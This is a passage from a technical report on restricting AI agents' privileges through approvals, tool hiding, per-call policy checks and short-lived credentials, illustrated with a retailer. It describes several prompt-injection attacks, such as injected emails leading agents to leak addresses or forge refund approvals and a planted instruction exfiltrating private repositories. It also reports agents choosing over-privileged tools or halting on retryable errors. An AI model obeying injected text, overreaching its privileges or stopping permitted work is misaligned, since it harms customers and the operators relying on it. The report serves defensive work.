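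*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. That would help the retailer's staff tell a draft email from a sent one at a glance.

A clear approval screen doesn't give users the expertise to judge what they are approving. Anthropic relied on approval in Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read commands. For Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, Anthropic concluded that users shouldn't have to judge such commands and ran the agent's code inside a sealed virtual machine instead.

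### Whether a person must always be involved

Two US officials disagreed about whether a person must always be involved in an agent's work at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk (2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let agents do the work and report back, but restrict their privileges and monitor them continuously.

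Phogat's position makes the most sense where mistakes are hard to reverse. He also stressed keeping personal and law enforcement information inside agency networks. Monitoring can detect a leak of that information but can't undo it. Restricting privileges doesn't prevent every mistake either, because an agent can make a bad decision with access it legitimately needs.

The time that approvals take supports Rojas's position. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take a person more than six and a half hours, while the remaining 3 would take less than two minutes. An agency that required a person to approve all 720 would probably get the inattentive clicking that Anthropic measured. The two officials may disagree less than they seem to if "in the loop" means that a person decides only the few most serious actions, but if it means every action, the evidence supports Rojas.

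Companies seem to be requiring less review. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* cites a survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and US, in which a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The article's author works for JumpCloud, which ran the survey and sells access management software. He doesn't define "high-risk" or say whether the earlier survey used a comparable sample, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Some organisations that stopped requiring human review may have replaced it with good automatic checks, while others may have just dropped it.

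### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the retailer pays 400 refunds above $50 each day. Of these, 380 average $80 and 20 average $400, and 2% of each group are wrong. That puts $768 a day at risk, including $160 from the 20 larger refunds. If staff review all 400 and catch 5% of the wrong ones, as the testers did after many prompts, they save about $38 a day.

If reviewers see only the 20 large requests, they must catch at least 24% of the bad ones to save as much. The testers caught only 17% even early in a session, which would save $27. With Hossain and colleagues' best screen, people caught 76%, which would save about $121. The rates come from different tasks, so the dollar figures only illustrate why raising the limit isn't enough unless the remaining requests are also easier to judge.

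Human approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo, since many others can be reviewed afterwards. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to choose which actions need approval. Developers classify actions by reversibility and impact, fixed rules block or allow some of them, and a person reviews the rest.

Reversibility can't be the only test, however. The retailer can't unsend any of its replies to messages in the inbox, but asking a person to approve hundreds of them a day would bring back the fatigue. It would do better to require approval only for replies that promise money or contain a customer's personal data.

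The bulk change is an easier case because it is rare and one request covers all 8,000 orders. If the approval screen shows trial-run results for each brand, the employee can catch a wrong deadline before approving the change.

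## Limiting which tools the model can see

The visible tools are the tools the harness offers the model at a given step, and the harness can change this list as the task moves on. While the agent answers a question about a parcel, the retailer can leave out the refund tool. The agent then can't request a refund, so no employee has to approve one.

### Absent tools and forbidden tools

A forbidden tool is on the model's list, but a policy check denies calls to it. The model can still attempt a refund, and the outcome depends on whether the check judges that attempt correctly. If the refund tool is absent from the list, the model can't make the attempt. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) contrasts rules that decide whether an attempted action is allowed with a tool list that decides whether the model can attempt it at all.

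Hiding a tool prevents its use only if the harness rejects every call to a tool that isn't on the current list. The refund tool's name may still be in the model's context from earlier in the session, or it may appear in an attacker's email. If the harness looks up names in the retailer's full set of tools, a call to the hidden tool will still run. Another tool may also be able to do the same thing as the hidden one. For example, an agent that can run any database command can change 8,000 records without the bulk-update tool.

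A denial does have some advantages. It shows the model that refunds exist but need approval, and it leaves a log entry that may be the first sign of an attack. If the refund tool is absent, the model may tell a customer that the retailer doesn't give refunds.

### Accuracy and safety

Developers shorten tool lists for two reasons. With fewer tools, a model reads less text and may pick the wrong tool less often. It can also do less damage when it makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app developers, recommends minimal tools to limit this kind of damage.

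A tool list that improves accuracy may not improve safety. Suppose the retailer has 300 tools, and software shows the model the five whose descriptions best match the customer's message. If an attacker writes about refunds, the refund tool will be among the five. Conversely, removing the bulk-update tool from a list of six would make the support agent much safer, but probably wouldn't change how often it picks the right tool for a lookup.

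### How the number of tools affects accuracy

Long tool lists became common with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services through programs called servers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli, et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

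*RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) tested whether a model chooses tools more accurately when software searches the tool descriptions first. The tests used web-search tasks and an older model, qwen-max-0125. With all the descriptions in its prompt, the model chose the right tool server 13.62% of the time. A simple keyword filter raised this to 18.20%. Ranking the descriptions by similarity in meaning to the request, and passing on only the best match, raised accuracy to 43.13% and cut the average prompt from 2,134 tokens to 1,084.

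A separate stress test varied the number of servers from 1 to 11,100. The success rate was above 90% with fewer than about 30 servers, and results were mixed with 31 to 70. Most trials failed with more than about 100.

These two results are hard to reconcile. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 200 tokens per tool description. At that length, a 2,134-token prompt would hold about ten descriptions, and the stress test suggests a model choosing among ten should be right more than 90% of the time, not 13.62%. Gan and Sun also report 20 trials per method, which on their own could only produce multiples of 5%. Their finding that search helps is plausible, but the reported size of the improvement is unreliable.

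Later tests used stronger models. In November 2025, Anthropic's *advanced tool use* introduced a search tool for large tool libraries. The model starts with only this tool in its context and uses it to load three to five others when needed. This cut token use by 85%. In Anthropic's internal tests, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Search removed a similar share of each model's errors, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 made far fewer errors to begin with.

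Anthropic's design shortens what the model reads but keeps the whole tool library accessible. A misled model can still search for the refund tool and load it, so the design doesn't reduce the agent's privileges.

Search can also miss the right tool. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that showing the model three of 121 tools cut token use by 99.6%, and that the search found a suitable tool for 97.1% of requests. For the other 2.9%, the model could not choose correctly because it was not shown a suitable tool.

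Repantis and colleagues at Meta measured both effects together. For each of 120 requests, they ranked 370 tools by how well the tools' descriptions matched the request, then showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the top-ranked tools and made it pick one. One method always showed five tools. Another used a small program trained to decide, for each request, when to stop adding tools.

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Right tool chosen when it was on the list | Right tool chosen overall |
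|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude's accuracy was 93.1% with the shorter lists and 87.1% with five tools, but these percentages cover different requests, so the drop doesn't show that the extra tools confused Claude. The five-tool list contains the right tool for more of the hard requests, where a similar tool ranks above the right one. For the 78 requests where the right tool ranked first, every list contained it, and Claude chose correctly about 75 times from the shorter lists and 74 times from five tools. Overall, Claude chose correctly on 88 requests with five tools and 86 with the shorter lists, too small a difference to show that either is better.

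Similar tools did cause errors. The right tool ranked second to fifth for 23 requests, and Claude picked it from the list of five in only 14 of them. So the number of tools probably matters less than how similar they are.

Repantis and colleagues also propose a measure of how selective a list is. If the right tool appears on a list of K tools out of N with probability P, and each request has one right tool, the score in bits is

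log₂(P / (K/N))

K/N is the chance that a random list of the same length would contain the right tool. The one-tool list scores log₂(0.650 × 370), or about 7.9 bits, and the five-tool list scores log₂(0.842 × 370 / 5), or about 6.0 bits. The one-tool list scores higher because it is more selective, even though it leads to fewer right choices, so a developer who maximised this score alone would hide too many tools.

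Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in these tests, still confused similar tools. Both it and Opus 4.5 now have successors, so the size of the effect in the latest models is uncertain. Opus 4.5 gained less than Opus 4, which suggests that the effect is shrinking. The effect hardly matters to the retailer, whose six tools take up perhaps 1,200 tokens and whose main reason to hide tools is safety.

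### How Risk-Aware Causal Gating chooses visible tools

Iyer and Babu propose a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which treats a visible tool as temporary authority. The method keeps track of the state, a set of established facts such as "draft written", and the goal, which is another set of facts. Every tool has a contract with a description and these five fields:

- Preconditions, the facts that must hold before the tool can run.
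- Effects, the facts that hold afterwards.
- Cost, which is 1 for every tool in their experiments.
- Risk, which is low for reading, medium for reversible changes, and high for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer value.
- Authorisations, the extra facts that must hold before a medium-risk or high-risk tool may appear.

The harness looks for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal. It scores each possible path as

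score = total cost + λ × total risk

where low risk counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4. It chooses the path with the lowest score. The operator sets λ, which determines how long a detour is worth taking to avoid a risky tool.

Suppose the agent has to remove a duplicate complaint from the inbox. It could delete the message in one high-risk step, for a score of 1 + 4λ. Or it could find the original, compare the two and move the duplicate to an archive. That takes three steps, one of them medium-risk, for a score of 3 + λ. With λ at 0.5, deleting scores 3 and archiving scores 3.5, so the harness plans to delete. With λ at 2, deleting scores 9 and archiving scores 5, so the harness plans to archive.

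The harness then shows the model only the next tool or tools on the chosen path, and hides any risky tool that lacks authorisation. If this leaves nothing, it shows the least risky trusted tool that could supply what is missing, such as one that asks the user to confirm. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tools and reports what is missing.

For example, the method could be applied to task (d) when a customer emails to ask where order 48213 is. The goal is "reply sent". The send tool requires a draft as a precondition and a confirmed recipient as an authorisation.

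| Step | New facts before the step | Visible tool | What the send tool still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which inbox to search | Search inbox | Draft and confirmed recipient |
| 2 | Which message to answer | Read message | Draft and confirmed recipient |
| 3 | Order number, confirmed recipient | Order lookup | Draft |
| 4 | Order status | Write draft | Draft |
| 5 | Draft | Send email | Nothing |

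With λ at 2, this path scores 15, which is 5 for its steps plus 2 × (1 + 4) for the draft and send tools. The send tool is on the path whatever the value of λ, because a reply can't be sent without it. The preconditions and authorisation keep the tool hidden until step 5.

In Iyer and Babu's version of this task, the tool that reads the message also confirms the recipient, using the address in the email's verified metadata rather than the text of the message. This follows a general rule about provenance, the record of where information came from and whether that source is trusted. Only trusted steps, such as a user's confirmation or a system check, may set an authorisation, so tools that copy or summarise outside text may not set one.

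The method protects the retailer's inbox less than it appears to in the trace. The model reads the message at step 2, and any hostile text is still in the context when the send tool appears at step 5. Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent bad arguments to an authorised tool, so the model might still send its reply to a different address. An attacker may not need a different address, because anyone can write to the inbox and the confirmed recipient is whoever wrote the message.

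The method would still stop the theft of a hundred customers' addresses, because answering a question about one order doesn't require the profile tool. If an employee asks only for a summary of the message, the send tool never appears.

### How the gate performed

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before its use is authorised or when the task doesn't need it. They added three wordings of a prompt injection to each of these 80 tasks, for 240 attacks. The agent was a simple program that obeyed an injection whenever the tool named in it was visible, which is a worst case because a real model might resist.

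| Which tools the agent sees | Tasks completed | Visible risky tools per step | Injections that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 26.00 | 100% | 29,875 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 100% | 3,414 |
| All whose preconditions hold | 100% | 1.51 | 75% | 2,464 |
| Next on the shortest path, ignoring risk | 100% | 0.20 | 25% | 1,252 |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0% | 1,241 |
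| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0% | 1,350 |

The keyword filter cut token use by 89% but stopped no attacks. Most of the protection came from showing the model only the next tool on a path to the goal. The risk penalty and authorisations removed the remaining 25%.

The method can also block legitimate work. Iyer and Babu looked at tasks that needed an authorised risky action and measured over-blocking as the share that failed because the tool never appeared. It was 0% when the risk penalty, λ, was 2, but 50% when λ was 0.5. The failures were tasks with a risky shortcut. The lower penalty led the harness to choose a plan that used the shortcut, but the authorisation rule hid the tool for it, so the task stopped.

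When the attacks were repeated with seven real models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the path filter that ignores risk let through exactly 25% of them with every model, and the full method let through none. The identical results are weak evidence of how well the models resist injections. The test software forced the model to pick a tool where possible, and the path filter often offers just one, so a model may have had no way to refuse. The full method's 0% follows from its design, because a model can't call a tool that the harness won't accept.

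The guarantee fails if untrusted text can set an authorisation. When attacks could forge an authorisation, the full method let through 25% of them, the same share as the path filter alone. At the retailer, this could happen if a model summarised each email into facts and recorded a customer's false claim that a manager had approved her refund as "refund approved".

The same two researchers designed the method, the tasks and the attacks, and they say the most important gap is the lack of a test on an independent benchmark. The 25% figure is just the share of their stress tasks that contained a shortcut (20 of 80). Each of those tasks also came with its goal already written as a set of facts. The retailer would have to derive that goal from an employee's or customer's request, and a model doing this could get the goal wrong and make the wrong tools visible.

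### Step-by-step filtering in AgenTRIM

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fujitsu that doesn't need preconditions or a formal goal. Before deployment, the system finds the agent's tools by analysing the code and running them, then labels each one by risk. By default, tools that change something are high-risk and tools that only read are low-risk.

While the agent works, the harness looks at which tools the model proposes to use next:

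- If they are all low-risk, the model keeps access to every low-risk tool.
- If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed.
- If they are mixed, it gets the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

Another model then judges each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

AgenTRIM relies much more on models than Iyer and Babu's method does. If a misled model proposes only a payment, the filter makes the payment tool available, and only the judge can stop the call. The judge's summary also draws on tool results, which may contain an attacker's text. AgenTRIM is therefore closer to a policy check than to a list that makes dangerous calls impossible.

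It has been tested on AgentDojo, an independent benchmark that simulates work in an office, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions that contain a prompt injection. The results below are averages of five runs with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
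| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| A model selects the tools once, at the start | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

Choosing tools once at the start stopped most attacks, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. AgenTRIM stopped more attacks without that loss. Its higher completion rate is probably not due to hiding tools, since repeating the user's request raised completion by about as much. AgenTRIM's progress summary also reminds the agent of its task, and completion dropped when Betser and colleagues removed the summary.

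AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as the undefended agent and costs about twice as much. GPT-4o is an old model, so a newer one might resist more of these attacks unaided and gain less from the defence. The attack wordings in AgentDojo predate AgenTRIM, so none was written to target its judge.

Most of the attacks that still worked used a read-only tool. One injected instruction is to visit a website, which the agent can do with the low-risk web tool. This injection appears in all 21 Slack tasks and succeeded about half the time. Betser and colleagues suggest that organisations label sensitive read-only tools as high-risk, but the agent completed steadily fewer tasks as more tools were labelled that way.

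Tool descriptions can also carry attacks. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent needs permission to use a tool, but the tool may also be a source of untrusted text. Betser and colleagues tested descriptions containing hidden instructions to call other tools. Such descriptions can mislead a model as soon as they enter its context. AgenTRIM replaces each description with one based on what the tool did when tested, which reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. A retailer that adds tools from outside suppliers should therefore review each tool's description as well as its permissions.

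### When a task needs a hidden tool

A customer's request can change during a conversation. For example, she may ask where her parcel is, learn that it is lost, and ask for a refund. If the model has only the lookup tool, it can't issue the refund, and it may have no information about anyone who can.

How often the right tool is left out depends on how developers choose the list. Using another set of 3,251 tools, Repantis and colleagues took 50 candidates for each request, always including the right one. The right tool was missing from the top five 35% of the time and from the top twenty 23% of the time. The chance of a miss also grows with the number of searches in a task. If each search finds the right tool 97.1% of the time, a task that needs five independent searches has about a 14% chance of at least one miss.

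The retailer can avoid search errors by writing a fixed list of the tools needed for each of its four tasks. It then has to decide which extra tools to leave visible. Suppose 3% of lookup conversations turn into refund requests, and moving one to the refund path costs $0.50 in extra checks and delay. Hiding the refund tool then costs an average of 1.5 cents per conversation. If leaving it visible leads to a wrong $40 refund in one conversation out of a thousand, that costs an average of 4 cents per conversation, so hiding it is cheaper. The case for hiding the bulk-update tool is much stronger, because customers never need it and a mistake could cost thousands of dollars. Hiding the order-lookup tool during a refund would save almost nothing and cause a lot of trouble.

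The model also needs a way to request tools it hasn't been given. In *MCP-Zero* (2025), the model can request tools repeatedly during a task as its needs change, so the first list doesn't have to be complete. But if the harness grants every request, an attacker's text can lead the model to request the refund tool.

The retailer could tell the agent in its instructions that refunds exist and give it a tool that only requests a transfer to the refund path. The harness would check that the customer owns the order before showing the refund tool, and would remove the tool once the refund is finished. An injected request could then start the checks but not skip them. The harness would still have to check the amount and order number in the refund call, because the model can choose the right tool and still pass it the wrong arguments.

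## Limiting what a tool call may do

Once the refund tool is on the model's list, the retailer can still limit each call. It can restrict:

- when the model may call the tool, for example only after a customer has asked for her money back;
- the arguments, such as the order number, the amount and the card that receives the money;
- the result, so that a lookup answering "where is my parcel?" returns the shipping status and leaves out the address;
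- what a sub-agent inherits, so that a helper drafting replies doesn't get its parent's power to issue refunds.

Surapani and colleagues argue that software should authorise every tool call separately, when the agent makes it. The common alternative is to give the agent a broad credential at the start and accept whatever the agent does with it.

### One refund through a policy check

A logged-in customer writes that her $40 tent arrived torn. The model calls the refund tool with an order number, an amount and her original card. Before running the call, the harness applies four rules:

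1. Identity: the customer's login session must still be valid.
2. Customer: the order must belong to the account that is logged in, and the money must go back to the card that paid.
3. Amount: this refund plus any earlier ones on the order can't exceed the price paid. If the total is above $50, an employee decides.
4. Expiry: the permission to refund ends 15 minutes after the customer's request, or as soon as one refund succeeds.

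| Call the model makes | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $40 on her $40 order | Allow | Every rule is satisfied |
| $400 on her $400 order | Ask | The total is above $50 |
| $40 on a stranger's order | Deny | The order belongs to another account |
| $45 on her $40 order | Deny | She paid only $40 |
| $40 on her $40 order, 20 minutes later | Deny | The permission has expired |

As with approval requests, the facts come from the company's own records, not from the model. The check looks them up again for every call because a call can be within its permissions even when the evidence for it is out of date, as *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out.

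The check can't tell whether the tent was really torn, so a lying customer still gets her $40, but no more than that.

### The same rules in a system prompt

The retailer could instead write these rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context. The model would usually follow them, but when it didn't, the harness would still run the call.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) used ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks, to measure how much such an instruction achieves. Each task has three ordinary tools and three with far more privilege than the task needs, and any of the six can finish the job. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal HR system or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary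 tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works, so the agent never needs the powerful tools.

The instruction told the model to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same level. The share of tasks in which the agent used a powerful tool fell from 77.2% to 53.5% for Qwen3.5-397B, from 16.0% to 4.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 7.9% to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose from 62.9% to 67.3%, though that model also finished more tasks. Claude's rate was low partly because it usually reported the errors and stopped. It completed only 32.0% of tasks even with the instruction.

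Newer models may do better, and the instruction is worth having. But these tasks contained no attacker, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers can search for the rare inputs that a model wrongly lets through.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who isn't entitled to it. Suppose the support agent has a credential that lets it read every order. A customer asks about order 48214, which belongs to her neighbour and which she can't open herself. The database checks only the agent's credential, which is valid, and returns the order.

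Popular development tools leave room for this mistake. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that by default they control which tools the model can use but do not authorise each call, with its actual arguments, before running it. A developer who relies on the defaults therefore still has to add the rule that the order must belong to the customer. The paper proposes a deterministic check called ScopeGate to authorise each call.

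The common remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person asking have permission for it. In an interview with Help Net Security, Vinay Thakker recommends giving the agent its own identity and attaching the requester's identity to each request. If the agent may read all orders and a customer may read and cancel only her own, the agent can read her orders for her but can't cancel them or read another customer's. Thakker advises against letting an agent use an employee's login, because the agent would have all of the employee's access and no one could tell their actions apart in the logs.

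Some jobs have no single requester. An agent that sorts the whole support inbox works for the business, so Thakker would give it only its own identity, with permission to read the queue and to change routing and labels.

The remedy also doesn't stop prompt injection, which Surapani and colleagues describe as a variant of the confused deputy problem in which the agent follows outside text using the user's authority. Suppose an employee asks the agent to work through the inbox, and a hostile email contains an instruction to look up customers' addresses. The check allows the lookup because both the agent and the employee may read addresses. It takes into account who started the task, but not who wrote the text that led to the call.

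A sub-agent can also become a deputy if its credential is broader than its parent's, because the parent can then get around its own limits by delegating. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents that prevents this by setting a ceiling on authority for the whole task before any text from the code repository or any tool output can influence it. When the agent delegates, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get, and that authority must fall within the ceiling.

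### Short-lived credentials

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. The program receives an access token with scopes that list what the program may do. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a kind of operation but not the particular values a task implies. For example, a scope can permit refunds but cannot limit the program to refunding $40 on order 48213. The paper proposes PAUTH, a system that authorises the specific operation. In the paper's own tests, PAUTH allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack, but this result needs independent confirmation.

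An agent with a broad access token can do a lot of damage. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository. The job needs two read-only tools, but a common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this.

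Tokens can also expire quickly. GitHub can issue tokens that last an hour and work only for named repositories. A stolen token soon stops working, though a thief who also has a refresh token can use it to get new ones. A proxy can keep the credential away from the agent by attaching it to each outgoing call.

Thakker warns that neither measure stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. An hour is enough time to send out a hundred customers' addresses, and a proxy that attaches credentials to any request will also attach them to malicious ones. The proxy then becomes a confused deputy itself, so it needs its own rules about which agent may do what.

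Expiry times are also a crude way to match access to a task. If a refund takes two minutes and its token lasts an hour, the agent can keep issuing refunds for 58 minutes after it has finished. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from removing authority the agent no longer needs. The retailer can remove that authority by revoking the token once the refund succeeds. Revocation isn't instant, because services may have cached the token, and requests already on their way will still go through.

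### Who writes the rules

The retailer's employees can write the refund rules themselves because they know the task in advance. That doesn't work for a general-purpose assistant. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast such an assistant with a phone app, whose developer can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent gets requests in ordinary language, and each may need quite different permissions from the last. Three research systems try to solve this. All three enforce the rules in code, but the rules come from different sources.

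In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), people write general rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on deleting databases. For each new task, a model writes more specific rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. Prohibitions take priority over permissions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it gives the agent the reason for the block so that the agent can try another way.

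The model can also revise the task's rules as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple, and the agent finds Apple's account number in a trusted list of recipients. The rules can then narrow from payments to anyone to payments to that account. Before a revision takes effect, a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) looks for any call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

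A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other revision needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of revisions did.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Progent's initial rules alone cut this to 2.5%, and revisions cut it to 1.0%, even though every expansion was approved automatically. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. For an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced successful attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%. These are all older models. The results can't be compared directly with AgenTRIM's, because attacks on the undefended agent succeeded much less often in AgenTRIM's test.

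No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them. But the test assumed that the reviewer would never approve unrestricted payments or a malicious address, and experiments on human approval suggest that many real reviewers would approve such things.

Progent guarantees only that permissions don't grow without approval. If the initial rules allow payments to anyone, they already allow a payment to a thief. An injected revision that restricted payments to the thief's account would pass the solver, because it only removes permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write the general rules. Progent also doesn't stop attacks that use only the permissions the task needs, such as a fake review that persuades an agent to book one legitimate hotel instead of another.

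*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) derives permissions from the services the agent uses. OAuth scopes form a hierarchy, so permission to manage orders, for example, includes permission to read them. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses this hierarchy and gives each permission a weight. An integer program (an optimisation over whole-number choices) then finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers the agent's plan. The user then approves that set. The method requires neither handwritten rules nor a model to judge what is safe.

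The smallest set isn't always unique. A refund might require either permission to read all orders and refund one of them, or full control of a single customer's account. Neither option includes the other. Whether exposing everyone's orders is worse than risking one whole account is a judgment, which MiniScope encodes in its costs. Permissions built from scopes are also as coarse as the scopes themselves. They can keep an attacker's text from reaching a service that the task doesn't use, but they can't limit a refund to $40.

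*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes all the rules for each task. The model is given the user's request, the tool documentation and context that a developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and email addresses. It is never given the contents of emails, so a hostile message can't influence the rules. The model also writes a reason for each rule so that people can check the rules.

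For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model's rules forbade deleting emails and allowed sending them only from the user to company addresses, with "urgent" in the subject. An attacker could still get the agent to send confidential material to a colleague who shouldn't have it, because the rules don't restrict the message body.

Using Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 tasks without any rules and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed rule that forbade only deletion, and none under a rule that forbade all changes. Conseca therefore prevented about one in seven of the tasks that the agent could otherwise do. The evidence on attacks is much more limited, because the test used a single planted email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to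 carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

A model that writes rules can make them too strict and too loose at once. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models left out permissions the work needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't need. Asking the model to be stricter would fix the second problem but probably make the first worse. The retailer should therefore write the rules for its four tasks itself. If it later offers a general assistant, it can let a model add restrictions for each request, as long as the model can't override the retailer's prohibitions. Progent applies its general rules first to prevent such overrides.

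### When needs emerge midway

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's latest email. Someone writing rules before the agent opens the email can't anticipate what it will need. If a model writes the rules after reading the email, whoever wrote the email can influence them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that clearing the agent's context and writing new rules would be secure, but the agent would lose the work it had done.

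The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. That leaves open who grants the requests. If a person decides each one, approval fatigue returns. The elastic least privilege proposed by Parkinson and colleagues in October 2026 tries to make most of these decisions automatic, using:

- a baseline, the small amount of authority that the agent always has;
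- an envelope, the most it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy;
- a ceiling, which forbids dangerous combinations whatever the agent can afford.

Between the baseline and the envelope, the agent pays for extra authority from a budget that refills over time. Each grant is a lease, which ends when it expires, when the agent gives it up or when the budget runs out. In the proposal's example, permission to read has a weight of 1 and lasts up to 60 minutes, while permission to write has a weight of 3 and lasts up to 20. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

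total weight held ÷ (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The example forbids holding untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something all at once. A session with one of these has φ = 1/3 and pays 1.5 times the basic price. A session with two has φ = 2/3 and pays three times the price. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

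Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing build and reads public bug reports, which are untrusted. The charge for permission to read the code is 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write to the public repository raises the total weight to 4 and adds a second part of the forbidden combination, so the charge rises to 4 × 3, or 12 units a minute. If the agent held both permissions for 20 minutes, the total would be 240 units. If it held only read permission for six minutes, held both for the next six and then gave them up, the total would be 93 units, including the surcharge.

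The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold, even if an attacker controls the agent. But in a simulated attack, the agent still gained read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is plenty of time to copy them. The ceiling, not the budget, stopped the agent from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that any authority whose misuse can't be undone should either fall under the ceiling or need approval for every use.

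The ceiling would also block the retailer's ordinary refunds, because the agent does all three things when it reads a customer's untrusted message, looks up her private order and moves money. Giving up access to the order after reading it wouldn't help, since what a session has already read still counts under the proposal. The retailer would need an approved exception for each refund, or a trusted component that passes only the order number and amount to a separate session.

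Nobody has tested the whole scheme, and its worked example is a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. The ToolPrivBench experiment did test part of its central assumption, that an agent will choose lower privilege if it can see each option's cost. The experiment added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without using a powerful tool.

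| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Many agents tried every ordinary tool once before turning to a powerful one, even though a retry would have worked. Adding labels to the instruction helped three of these models, but GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone. The agents had no budget or leases, so the experiment can't show whether those would change their behaviour. For now, the parts of the proposal that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as leases and the ceiling, look more useful than the prices.

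### Screens and command lines

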